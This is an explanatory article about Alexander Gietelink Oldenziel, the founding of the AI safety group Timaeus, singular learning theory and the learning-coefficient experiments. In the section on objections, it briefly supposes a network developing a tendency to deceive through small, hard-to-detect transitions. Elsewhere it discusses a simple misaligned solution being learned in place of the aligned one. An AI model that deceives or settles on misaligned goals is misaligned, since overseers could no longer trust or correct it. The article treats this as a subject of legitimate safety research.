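# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and the founding of Timaeus

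## How Timaeus was founded and what Gietelink Oldenziel did there

Timaeus was a nonprofit AI safety group that used a branch of mathematical statistics to study how neural networks learn. It announced itself in October 2023. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, then a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, co-founded it and was in charge of strategy and outreach. In 2026 most of its leaders helped found a larger organisation, Resolution.

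The group worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, even in situations nobody tested. This is hard with neural networks because nobody writes their behaviour by hand. Training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical parameters until its errors on the data are small, but reading them does not show what procedure the network carries out. Interpretability research tries to find that procedure by examining the network's internals as well as its outputs.

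Timaeus started from singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. SLT describes how models learn when many different parameter settings give the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. Much of classical statistics assumes this does not happen. Developmental interpretability uses the theory to study how a network's internal structure forms during training. The founders expected a good deal of that structure to appear in phase transitions, which are shifts from one kind of solution to another. If researchers could detect these shifts, they might catch a dangerous capability or value while it was still forming.

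### From a series of posts to an organisation

The project began as an effort to teach SLT to alignment researchers. Jesse Hoogland, who had a master's degree in theoretical physics, and Gietelink Oldenziel introduced the theory in a sequence of posts on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. In April 2023, organisers announced a two-week seminar in Berkeley that summer. They wanted to teach alignment researchers the theory, start collaborations and build new tools, and they designed the introductory week for anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree. The listed speakers included Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland and three academics who already worked on SLT: Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Shaowei Lin.

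The seminar opened on 19 June. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, described a first week of tutorials, live-streamed from the Topos Institute in Berkeley, and a second week of research talks. About 40 people attended in person and 140 online. Lin argued that the theory was relevant to alignment because serious progress would probably need a breakthrough in understanding the knowledge and computation inside AI systems, though this understanding would not solve alignment on its own.

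According to *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), the founders began planning an organisation that same month. Stan van Wingerden had the same Amsterdam physics degree as Hoogland and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. In July, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel published the research agenda for developmental interpretability with Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Two open calls followed in August, one for research assistants and one for conference participants.

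In September 2023 several members of the circle met again for the University of Amsterdam's *Machine Learning, Singularity Theory and Phase Transitions*, an informal four-day workshop. Its programme is the most detailed surviving description of anything Gietelink Oldenziel did for the project in person. He had an hour on the first morning to cover Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with a probability for every parameter setting and revises those probabilities as data come in. His session followed Zach Furman's introduction to machine learning and came before the mathematician Simon Pepin Lehalleur started on the difference between regular and singular models.

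In the planned talk, he was to show how an ordinary neural network fits into Watanabe's version of this framework, while warning the audience that practitioners train networks quite differently. He would then define the quantities that track how well a model is learning. The most important for what followed was the free energy, which scores how well the model accounts for the data when averaged over all its parameter settings. He was also to work through the simple case of fitting a function to noisy observations, where Watanabe's abstract measure of error becomes the familiar distance between the function the model predicts and the true one.

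Gietelink Oldenziel's job that week was to introduce newcomers to the theory. He knew the mathematics well enough to teach a mixed audience of mathematicians and machine-learning people the foundations they needed before the harder material. Pepin Lehalleur gave four of the later talks, and van Wingerden led the session on computing the theory's central quantity in practice.

### The announcement of October 2023

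The founders announced Timaeus on 22 October 2023 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. They described it as a remote-first organisation that aimed to make fundamental breakthroughs in technical alignment using ideas from mathematics and the sciences. They had a first grant of $142,000 through the funding platform Manifund, and two advisers from the alignment field, Evan Hubinger and David Dalrymple. They named the organisation after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements of the world to the regular solids. The founders conceded that Plato's theory was wrong but said it contained the germ of a good idea, that mathematics is unreasonably effective in understanding nature.

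The two surviving versions of the announcement agree on three of the founders' roles. Hoogland was Executive Director, van Wingerden had "Operations & Finances", and Gietelink Oldenziel had "Strategy & Outreach".

The EA Forum and LessWrong versions describe Murfet's role differently. On the EA Forum, van Wingerden and colleagues list him first in a core team of four, as Research Director. The LessWrong version lists a core team of three and mentions Murfet separately below them, as the person who established the agenda "that we are contributing to". It also lacks the EA Forum version's plan to pilot a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at Murfet's university, and it describes the group's focus as research, rather than "research and research-training".

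The LessWrong text is probably the later of the two, because it lists one collaborator, Jake Mendel, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, while the EA Forum version lists him as an independent researcher. That looks like an update. If so, somebody removed Murfet from the core team list after publication. Timaeus's later statements do not fully settle whether he was on the team. In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus counted three core team members, two research assistants and a research lead, and treated Murfet's Melbourne group as close collaborators. A year later Timaeus said it had begun as "a team of four", which fits the EA Forum list. Murfet eventually gave up tenure to direct Timaeus's research. He may well have led the science from the beginning while the university still employed him, in which case the two versions differ more about his formal status than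 about what he did.

In the launch announcement, the founders said the strongest critique of developmental interpretability they knew of was that, although phase transitions do occur in the training of neural networks, nobody yet knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment work. Finding out was one of their top priorities.

A reader then asked in the comments on Timaeus's LessWrong post whether any phase transitions, in the strict sense that physicists use, had been established in networks bigger than toy examples. In reply, the group distinguished two meanings of the term. In one, a network's training path lingers near one solution and then moves to another, which often shows up as a sudden drop in error. In the other, Bayesian probability jumps from one region of parameter settings to another as data accumulate. SLT is directly about the second kind. The group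 said that its existence in networks beyond toy size was "not established yet", though they were reasonably confident of it. Timaeus's research programme therefore rested on a premise that its founders still had to test.

### What strategy and outreach covered

In its first progress report, Timaeus listed two main activities, research and outreach. It defined outreach as introducing its techniques to other researchers and organisations and advocating for those techniques.

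In their announcement, van Wingerden and colleagues argued that AI safety had too few senior researchers and too little capacity for mentoring. The young people already in the field would grow into those roles, but the founders thought the problem too large and urgent to wait for them, so they wanted to recruit established scientists. SLT was supposed to help because physicists and geometers with no other way into alignment could recognise the mathematics and start on a concrete project straight away.

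The founders themselves raised the objection that bringing more scientists into the field might speed up AI capabilities as well as safety, and that progress in the theory might do the same. They answered that scientists were beginning to think about AI risk anyway, so the open questions were when they would contribute and what they would work on. This is a good reason to guide newcomers towards safety work, but it doesn't address the worry about acceleration, because successful outreach makes scientists contribute sooner. The founders promised to have "institutional forms" for handling the risk in place by the end of their current research sprint, and were seeking advice from other alignment researchers in the meantime. When asked in the comments about publication, Timaeus said that it did not publish by default and decided project by project.

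Most of the programme consisted of meetings. It continued after Berkeley and Amsterdam with a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, then a conference in Oxford and online demonstration days for junior researchers in November. The Oxford conference lasted seven days and drew academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. The organisers then ran a two-day programme to introduce senior researchers to long-term open problems in one part of the agenda, a direct attempt to recruit established scientists. By February 2024 members of Timaeus had also given talks at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and several universities. A year later Timaeus also named policymakers among the people it wanted to reach.

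It is harder to say how much of this was Gietelink Oldenziel's own work. He signed the July 2023 agenda and the October announcement, spoke in Berkeley and was on the programme in Amsterdam. A Timaeus hiring notice of July 2024 and the group's annual report of February 2025 were posted on LessWrong under his name. In its first progress report, Timaeus named only Hoogland from the core team as a contributor to its research papers, and credited its explanatory posts to Hoogland and van Wingerden. That would make sense if Gietelink Oldenziel spent his time on people and events, but the same report describes the talks and conferences as the work of "we", without naming anyone.

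His part in the group's decisions is unknown. Neither the announcement nor the two progress reports explain who chose the research directions, the funders to approach or the people to hire. In early 2025, successful applicants to Timaeus had a screening call with Hoogland and van Wingerden, and Gietelink Oldenziel had no stated part in the hiring process. He was one of four people who signed the July agenda, which shows that he supported the programme and helped to present it, but attributing particular ideas in it to him would be a guess. "Strategy" may have meant a large say in Timaeus's direction, or mainly responsibility for its external relations.

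### The ILIAD conferences and their Proceedings

While still publishing on Timaeus's behalf, Gietelink Oldenziel started a second venture with a wider scope than SLT. In June 2024, *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited researchers to a conference on theoretical alignment. Nora Ammann had co-founded PIBBSS, a programme that brings scientists from other disciplines into AI safety. The conference was mathematically focused and free to attend, and participants could propose and lead their own sessions. *Announcing ILIAD* described the goal as "nothing less than finding the True Names of AI alignment", a True Name being the field's slang for a definition that captures a concept exactly. The confirmed speakers included Murfet and Hoogland, as well as Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, who had their own theoretical programmes independent of SLT.

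About 120 people attended a conference at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, from 28 August to 3 September 2024. A second conference, called "ODYSSEY" in *Announcing ILIAD2*, was held there from 25 to 29 August 2025. Timaeus listed ODYSSEY on its website among its efforts to spread its research, with PIBBSS and another research group, Simplex, as partners. The conferences were thus at least partly Timaeus's outreach, and it would be artificial to treat them as a career separate from Gietelink Oldenziel's work there.

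He and the physicist Jess Riedel also tried to give the field something like a journal. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, wrote that some academics found alignment research sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and prone to repeating earlier work, while some alignment researchers found academic work slow and incremental and thought it avoided the hard problems. The two editors saw substantial truth in many of these complaints, and wanted a venue with the careful reading of a journal and the speed of an internet forum. In the Timaeus announcement, the problem had been that established scientists had no way into alignment. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel added that alignment researchers had nowhere to send conceptual work for expert criticism.

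The first issue contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. The process had taken more than eight months, which Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel called "silly". They also acknowledged that many reviewers had judged work outside their expertise, because reviews were assigned at random among the people who submitted papers. They had been unsure whether enough people would submit to the trial, but enough did.

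For the second issue, they redesigned the process on the premise that researchers' time is the scarce resource. They aimed to finish reviews within two months and to pay about $200 for a useful review, whether favourable or not, and twice that for an exceptional one. Each accepted paper would carry two abstracts, one by its authors and one by a reviewer. The reviewer would write the abstract they wished they had read before starting the paper. Readers would then learn what an expert thought of the work, whereas in a conventional journal they learn only that it was accepted. They also raised the possibility of a permanent journal for alignment research, and in March 2026 Gietelink Oldenziel was among those who announced that one was coming.

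### From Timaeus to Iliad

The conferences grew into an organisation, Iliad, which started in May 2025 and a year later was describing itself as "an umbrella organization for applied math for AI alignment". Iliad is a nonprofit that runs courses and conferences, incubates research organisations and an academic journal, and has its own research team.

Training takes up much of Iliad's effort. Its *Announcement* of early 2026 launched two programmes in London, which grew out of a pilot residency with PIBBSS: the Iliad Intensive, a month-long taught course, and the Iliad Fellowship, three months of supervised research. The Intensive had about 16 participants in April 2026, about 15 in June and about 37 in August, when it moved to Berkeley for one round. Applications per cohort rose tenfold between April and September. These are Iliad's own figures, from a recruitment post by its director of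 education, who also wrote that "Iliad is a chaotic place" and that staff had finished almost all of the first course's modules at most two days before teaching them.

The most direct testimony about Gietelink Oldenziel's strengths comes from the same post, where the director of education calls him "our executive director" and writes that the course "benefited tremendously" from the network he had built over the years. A colleague trying to attract applicants has reason to be generous, but around fifteen people wrote the curriculum, each on their own speciality, and a new organisation could hardly have assembled them without somebody who already knew them. Timaeus had wanted to reduce the shortage of senior researchers by recruiting established scientists, while Iliad addresses the same shortage by training people with strong mathematics who are new to the field.

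It is unclear when or how Gietelink Oldenziel's post at Timaeus ended, and neither he nor the group seems to have announced his departure. The annual report of 20 February 2025 is the last Timaeus post under his name, and from that April his announcements were for ILIAD and then for Iliad. By January 2026 Timaeus's research engineers reported to van Wingerden and its research scientists to Murfet, but this doesn't establish whether Gietelink Oldenziel still had a position there. He was running Iliad by August 2026 at the latest. He could have left Timaeus at almost any point between February 2025 and August 2026, or gradually as Iliad took up more of his time.

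When Resolution presented its founding team in 2026, it named Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. Gietelink Oldenziel was not on the list, and Resolution did not comment on his absence. He has continued to explain Timaeus's ideas to outsiders. On 1 October 2026 he published "Simplex vs Timaeus: Round One", a comparison of the two groups' research agendas, because people kept asking him how they differed.

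## Why singular learning theory was expected to help with alignment

Timaeus's founders hoped to use the learning coefficient, a number from Watanabe's theory that measures how complex a solution is, to detect when a network was changing in a way that mattered for safety. According to the theory, a learner can keep a simple solution for a long time and then switch abruptly to a more complex one as it gets more data.

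### The learning coefficient and the free energy formula

A model's loss is its average error on the data, and its loss landscape is the surface formed by that error across all possible parameter settings. Training moves the network downhill on this surface. The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much room the parameters have to change at the bottom of a valley without raising the loss much.

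Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero the volume shrinks too, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor it does so as a power of ε:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

In a model with a single parameter w and loss w², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so their volume is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the interval is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴. The w⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum, so more settings do almost as well as the best one, and λ is lower.

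λ counts as a measure of complexity because it measures how precisely the good parameters must be specified. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to locate the good parameters. In the regular models of classical statistics, every parameter contributes 1/2 to λ, so measuring complexity amounts to counting parameters. In singular models, which include neural networks, different parameter settings can give the same behaviour, and λ can be far lower than half the parameter count. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, names this as a key reason classical theory often fails to explain the success of neural networks.

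The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of a particular solution, so researchers can compare a network at different points in training. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* explains that models with different coefficients are qualitatively different, but models may still differ if their coefficients are the same.

The learning coefficient matters for learning because of Watanabe's free energy formula. A Bayesian learner weights each parameter setting by its prior probability and by how well it fits the n data points seen so far. Adding up these weights over a region of parameter space and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy, F. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. For large n, to leading order,

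F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region. The first term is the cost of inaccuracy. The second is the cost of complexity, and a rough argument shows where it comes from: after n data points, only settings within about 1/n of the best loss are still plausible, their volume is about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n.

The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to the number of data points, n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with ln n. A simple, inaccurate solution can therefore be more probable than a complex, accurate one until there is enough data. In an invented example, solution A has λ = 10, and solution B has λ = 30 but a loss 0.01 lower. B becomes more probable when its gain in accuracy, 0.01n, exceeds its extra complexity penalty, 20 ln n.

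| Data points (n) | B's gain in accuracy | B's extra complexity cost | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184.2 | More than 10^36 to 1 for A |
| 19,000 | 190 | 197.0 | 1,100 to 1 for A |
| 19,800 | 198 | 197.9 | About even |
| 20,500 | 205 | 198.6 | 600 to 1 for B |

The learner is almost certain of A for the first 19,000 data points, but after another 1,500 it is almost certain of B. This is a phase transition in the sense of SLT, and it happened without any change in the nature of the data.

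The odds in the table leave out the formula's smaller terms, which would move the crossing point. The formula is also exact only in the limit of infinite data. Dmitry Vaintrob objects in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that, because networks have so many parameters, the formula's errors at realistic amounts of data could be enormous, even exponential in something like the number of parameters.

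### The theory of impact in 2023

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, turned this mathematics into a plan for alignment. Interpretability researchers usually take a finished network apart. The four authors wanted to watch the network being built, in the way that a developmental biologist studies an animal by following the embryo. Their argument for why this would help with safety has four steps:

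1. Much of the important structure in a network forms in phase transitions.
2. Quantities from SLT, such as the learning coefficient, can detect these transitions.
3. People evaluating the network then know when to look for new structure, and in which of its weights.
4. Developers can stop or change the training before a dangerous capability or value forms.

Hoogland and colleagues called this the "mundane" form of the agenda. In its "profound" form, the full record of a network's transitions would help reveal the program the network had learned. They took this idea from the Curry-Howard correspondence, a result in logic that lets one identify certain programs with a transcript of how they were built from basic parts.

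They gave three reasons for focusing on phase transitions. Other researchers had already reported them in training, for example when language models form induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Transitions should be easy to find, because in physics some measurable quantities diverge when they occur. They might also be similar across networks, just as organs are arranged the same way in every mouse, and a science of interpretability needs some such regularity.

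The second and third of these reasons rely on the physics of second-order transitions, in which a system changes continuously but some of its properties diverge. The jump from A to B in the example above is a first-order transition, and Murfet later classified the Bayesian transitions he was looking for as first-order too. SLT allows for both kinds, but the analogy with physics supports the agenda less than it first seems to.

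Hoogland and colleagues also listed four ways in which the agenda might fail, which they called the "Axes of Failure":

- **Too infrequent:** only a few important structures form in transitions, and the network acquires almost everything else gradually.
- **Too frequent:** transitions happen almost constantly, with no good way to pick out the ones that matter.
- **Too large:** many transitions involve most of the network, so researchers have to interpret the whole thing again each time.
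- **Too isolated:** the structures do form in transitions, but nobody can put them together into an understanding of the final model.

They had some evidence against the "too large" case, because other researchers had found that networks can perform very well even when training can move them in only a few directions. For the other cases, they planned six months of "sanity checks" on known examples before building new tools.

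### Objections to the four steps

The commenter on Timaeus's announcement who asked about networks bigger than toy examples had another explanation for the apparent transitions. Many networks have S-shaped loss curves, where the error falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This can happen without a jump between minima. If two components are useful only in combination, neither improves much until the other has partly formed, and then each speeds up the other. The commenter thought this probably explained induction heads.

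Murfet wrote Timaeus's reply, which distinguished "dynamical" transitions, which occur in training, from transitions in Bayesian probability. In a dynamical transition, training lingers near critical points, where the loss surface is level. Critical points also dominate the phases of Bayesian learning, so one can ask whether a Bayesian transition "stands behind" a given dynamical one. Suppose training moves from solution A to solution B, which has lower loss. Murfet said that, with enough data, the only real obstacle to a matching Bayesian transition is the requirement that B also have the higher learning coefficient. Otherwise B would be both simpler and more accurate, and Bayesian learning would never favour A.

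Researchers can estimate the two coefficients and compare them, which makes a vague claim testable. The test is fairly weak, because passing it shows that a Bayesian learner would switch from A to B at some amount of data, but not that this is why the network switched during training. The commenter accepted the distinction and asked that people who write "phase transition" say whether they mean an S-shaped curve or something stricter. Timaeus later preferred the term "developmental stage".

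Another commenter suspected that a detector for transitions would go off all the time. Murfet expected transitions to vary in size, with the large ones much easier to find, so that researchers would not be overwhelmed by small ones. He then suggested a way the agenda could fail that was not on the original list. There might be a few big, obvious transitions and many tiny ones, with nothing in between, and everything relevant to alignment might be among the tiny ones, which take a lot of computing power to study. This may be the most worrying possibility, because a network could develop a tendency to deceive without being reorganised as a whole.

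Timing is also a problem. Mikhail Samin asked under the July agenda whether researchers could see a transition coming. Murfet answered that performance in training and testing lags behind the underlying change, and that in a toy model the learning coefficient had shown a transition under way before performance did. He did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it began to form. Developers would need advance warning to stop a capability from forming at all, and Murfet offered detection during the transition at best.

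John Wentworth thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case. He argued that between transitions a network changes slowly enough for people to see where its behaviour is heading and respond. Extrapolation fails during a transition, so transitions are what safety researchers most need to detect. If he is right, the agenda could be worthwhile even if most structure forms gradually. But his argument assumes that people would notice a gradual change, which they will do only if they measure the right thing. Murfet pointed out elsewhere that the loss averages over thousands of subtasks, so a new circuit that affects one of them may barely change it.

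### What the theory leaves unexplained

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability* for LessWrong's annual retrospective and called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment. Kosoy wrote that few others tried to understand deep learning "head on" with a powerful mathematical tool. Kosoy would have put less emphasis on phase transitions and more on generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on inputs it was not trained on. Alignment methods are useful only if they generalise correctly, and a good enough theory of generalisation might even help specify how an AI system should infer people's values from their behaviour.

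Kosoy thought SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning if somebody found two missing pieces. The first is how Bayesian inference, which SLT describes, relates to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step-by-step method developers use to train networks. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so no real network learns that way. The second is an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models.

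The agenda acknowledged the first gap. It noted that a single training run resembles a single particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. Its conjecture was that most of the "phase transitions" reported in training were nonetheless genuine in the SLT sense, because the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both processes. This is reasonable, but a common cause doesn't guarantee that the two processes pass through the same solutions in the same order.

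Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) concentrated on the second gap. Skalse described a learning machine that fits degree-four polynomials using 15 parameters where five would do. SLT applies to this machine, yet it can be set up so that a function that looks like an implausible guess has a lower learning coefficient than one that looks simple. A low coefficient therefore means that a function is simple for that particular machine to represent, which need not match what people mean by simple. Skalse argued that predicting how neural networks generalise requires further assumptions about which functions their parameters tend to produce.

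Murfet conceded most of this. He distinguished how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalise well at all from why neural networks do so on real data. He thought SLT came close to answering the first question, given some technical conditions, but was far from answering the second. He also agreed that introductory posts about SLT had led some readers to believe otherwise. For the time being, he thought the theory's value lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

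Skalse agreed that SLT would probably be useful for that, and granted that the polynomial example was pathological and that low coefficients almost certainly go with simplicity in real networks. Vaintrob defended the theory's notion of complexity as the right one for studying learning, but he thought many people underestimated the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested listing what people want from the theory alongside its current claims.

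Little technical disagreement remained by the end of the exchange. Murfet had accepted that generalisation was the area where the theory explained least about neural networks in particular, so the case for the agenda in 2023 depended heavily on phase transitions. About a year later, Kosoy's review favoured moving the emphasis to generalisation.

### The risk of speeding up AI capabilities

The founders had admitted at launch that progress in the theory might speed up AI capabilities, and they did not publish by default. But Timaeus judged at the time that none of its priority projects posed a significant risk of this kind. One commenter thought there should be a strong presumption in favour of publishing research like this. Samin had asked in July whether a method for predicting transitions would help to advance capabilities, and Murfet addressed only the technical half of the question.

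Murfet defended recruiting academics more fully in another discussion, arguing that the people able to do alignment research are largely the same people able to do capabilities research, and that they will publish one or the other. He admitted that academics would drift towards work that served both purposes, and that recruiting many of them would weaken the alignment community's influence over what gets published, but he still favoured recruiting them "aggressively".

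His argument works well for a machine-learning researcher who would otherwise be improving image recognition. It is weaker for the geometers and physicists whom SLT was supposed to attract, since many of them would not otherwise have worked on AI.

### The 2025 version: choosing the data

By February 2025 the group had a broader argument. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. Testing alone can't rule this out. They add that most current alignment methods, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and training on human preferences, work by changing the data the model learns from. Developers are therefore programming the model indirectly, without knowing how changes in the data change its behaviour.

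The theory of impact now follows a chain of four kinds of structure, which the group calls the "S4 correspondence". Patterns in the data shape the geometry of the loss landscape, which shapes the course of learning, which in turn shapes the algorithm the network ends up with. Researchers would learn to "read" the algorithm from the geometry, and then to "write" it by choosing the right data, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call "patterning".

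Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free energy formula to explain why good data may not be enough. In the example above, A could be a simple but misaligned solution, and B the complex, aligned one that the developers wanted. The data specify B perfectly, in that B has the lowest loss, but a Bayesian learner will favour A until it has seen about 19,800 data points. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that satisfies most of the training examples could easily be simpler than the values themselves. They also warn that developers who compress a model to run on a phone tend to give up some accuracy for lower complexity, which also favours simple solutions like A.

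In 2023 the founders mainly thought of a transition as the moment when something dangerous might appear. In this argument the danger is that training stops before the transition to the aligned solution. The simple solution is sometimes the better one, though. In an experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite as support, small networks first approached a simple solution that generalised and then moved to a complex one that memorised the training data. Which solution developers should want depends on the case, and they can't work it out from the formula.

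The new version depends less on abrupt transitions, since data could shape a network's algorithm just as well through gradual change. It still needs Kosoy's first missing piece. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that the solutions SGD favors change during training as a Bayesian learner's would with more data. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because the model's actions help determine the data, while the standard theory assumes independent samples.

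They also reply to two opposing views. To people who think trial and error will be enough, they answer that engineers built steam engines by tinkering until higher pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents, and that safety then required thermodynamics. This is some reason to want a theory of deep learning, but it doesn't show that SLT is the right one. They concede it is "quite plausible" that the necessary understanding is out of reach, but reply that science has overcome barriers that looked just as impassable.

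### What Gietelink Oldenziel wrote under his own name

Gietelink Oldenziel is the fifth of eight authors on *You Are What You Eat*, which lists his affiliations as Timaeus and University College London. The paper credits Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts with equal contributions. Neither the paper nor the July 2023 agenda shows which ideas were his.

In a comment on another researcher's post, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that classical learning theory is flawed because it predicts that neural networks should overfit, memorising their training data and failing on new cases, when in fact they don't. He called SLT the "correct way to understand this". Murfet was more cautious. He thought the theory could nearly explain how such models are able to avoid overfitting, but not why neural networks actually do.

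Gietelink Oldenziel supported agent foundations as well as SLT. In another comment he described himself as "strongly on the Agent Foundations train", meaning conceptual and mathematical work on what agency and intelligent behaviour are. He was puzzled that so few people worked on the subject outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of it began. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, he, Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott discussed how to strengthen the field. He wanted researchers who really cared about alignment and didn't use the word as a cover for a favourite topic. He also wanted them to believe that the problem needs scientific and conceptual progress, because experiments alone can't guarantee safety. They should also have accepted the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods using more and more computing power tend to beat clever hand-built designs.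 He complained that some academics still refused to take large language models seriously.

SLT fits these criteria well because it is a mathematical theory that people can apply to the networks developers actually build. It also suits his view of how to recruit academics. "You don't convince academics with money," he wrote. "You convince them with ideas." They need to see that a problem is tractable, interesting and suited to the methods they have spent years learning.

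Another passage in the dialogue is probably his too, since Ammann and MacDermott had already given their opening statements. Its author argues that much scientific progress comes from small groups that build up specialised knowledge over many years and look opaque from outside. The author also claims that most of academia does work that is predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad, and gives a "conservative estimate" of 90 to 95 per cent for the sciences. Because it is hard to tell in advance which groups are valuable, the author thinks alignment funders should act like venture capitalists and make many highly specific bets. On this view, Timaeus was one bet among several, and someone could support it without thinking that SLT would solve alignment.

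Murfet described the relation between the two fields similarly. He works on different mathematics but defends agent foundations as one of the few sources of intuition about alignment problems that may appear only with much more advanced systems. Gietelink Oldenziel also recognised a risk common to both fields. In a discussion of research secrecy, he agreed that theoretical insight into agency and intelligence has a real chance of improving AI capabilities.

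## What the experiments showed about the research bets

In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus named two main uncertainties about its research: whether anyone could measure SLT's central quantities in realistic networks, and whether structure in neural networks forms in phase transitions. A year later, Timaeus thought it had dealt with most of its doubts about measurement and basic science, but it acknowledged a third uncertainty about whether the work would make AI systems safer. The evidence is strongest for measurement in networks so simple that mathematicians know the right answer, and weakest for safety.

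Timaeus does not deserve all the credit for the early results. It wrote that the first two papers on its list were mostly or entirely finished before it launched. Judging by their dates, these were the first versions of the Lau and Chen papers discussed below, which came mainly from Murfet's circle in Melbourne. Gietelink Oldenziel is not an author on any of the experimental papers in this section.

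### How researchers estimate the learning coefficient

In a network with millions of parameters, nobody can directly compute the volume of nearly-as-good settings on which the LLC depends. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the LLC by disturbing the network's weights and seeing how much worse it gets:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Take many small steps. Each one follows the slope of the loss downhill on a random batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards the starting point so that they stay in its neighbourhood.
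3. Discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps and subtract the loss at the starting point.
5. Multiply the result by n/ln n, where n is the number of data points.

The second step uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If the volume of parameters within ε of the best loss grows as ε^λ, noise of the strength used here raises the loss by λ ln n/n on average, where n is the number of data points. Multiplying the increase by n/ln n therefore gives an estimate of λ, the LLC. With a million data points, the multiplier is about 72,400, so an average increase of 0.001 gives an estimated LLC of about 72. In a flat valley, most disturbances raise the loss only slightly, so the estimate is low.

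Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row with nothing nonlinear in between. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the model is singular. Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula for the learning coefficients of these networks. Lau and colleagues generated about 100 random networks at each of five sizes, from roughly a thousand to 10 million parameters, and 54 more with roughly 100 million. The estimates closely followed the values from Aoyagi's formula across the whole range, even when the researchers first had to find the solution by ordinary training.

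The test relied on Aoyagi's formula, which gives the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, so the solution being tested might have had a higher one. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this uncertainty by calculating exact values at individual solutions. They compared five sampling methods. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, those with the most freedom to vary. At the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, many of its runs diverged. A version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each parameter performed best overall, although it overestimated the LLC at typical solutions. They could test typical solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating exact values for larger networks takes too much computation.

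They also explained why nobody has proved that the method works. The existing proofs assume that the slope of the loss doesn't increase too quickly as one moves away from a solution. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails with two or more layers. Their experiments show that sampling near a solution gives useful answers anyway, and they call the reason an open problem. It was still open in August 2026, when *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* repeated that SGLD estimates have no convergence guarantee and that calibrating them can be demanding. The exact method in that paper works for any polynomial in two variables, but neural networks typically have far more variables.

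For ordinary networks, there is no known true LLC to compare estimates with. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. The settings that gave higher test accuracy also gave a lower LLC, even though the training loss had fallen to zero in most runs and could no longer be used to distinguish the networks. The LLC is therefore informative for comparing similar networks, but this result is little evidence that any particular estimate is right. The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. Lakkapragada had to tune those settings to keep the calculation numerically stable when using the estimates to study grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

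### The claim of scaling to billions of parameters

In February 2025 Timaeus announced that it had scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". It had feared that larger models would need far more samples, but found that a few hundred often gave consistent measurements. This meant the techniques needed less compute than feared, but it didn't show that the measurements were accurate, since a biased method can give the same wrong answer every time.

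Public evidence came that October in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each estimate used four sampling chains of 100 to 200 steps, and the largest model took about three and a half hours on a single high-end processor. They then checked the estimates against an independent measurement of how far they could compress the same models.

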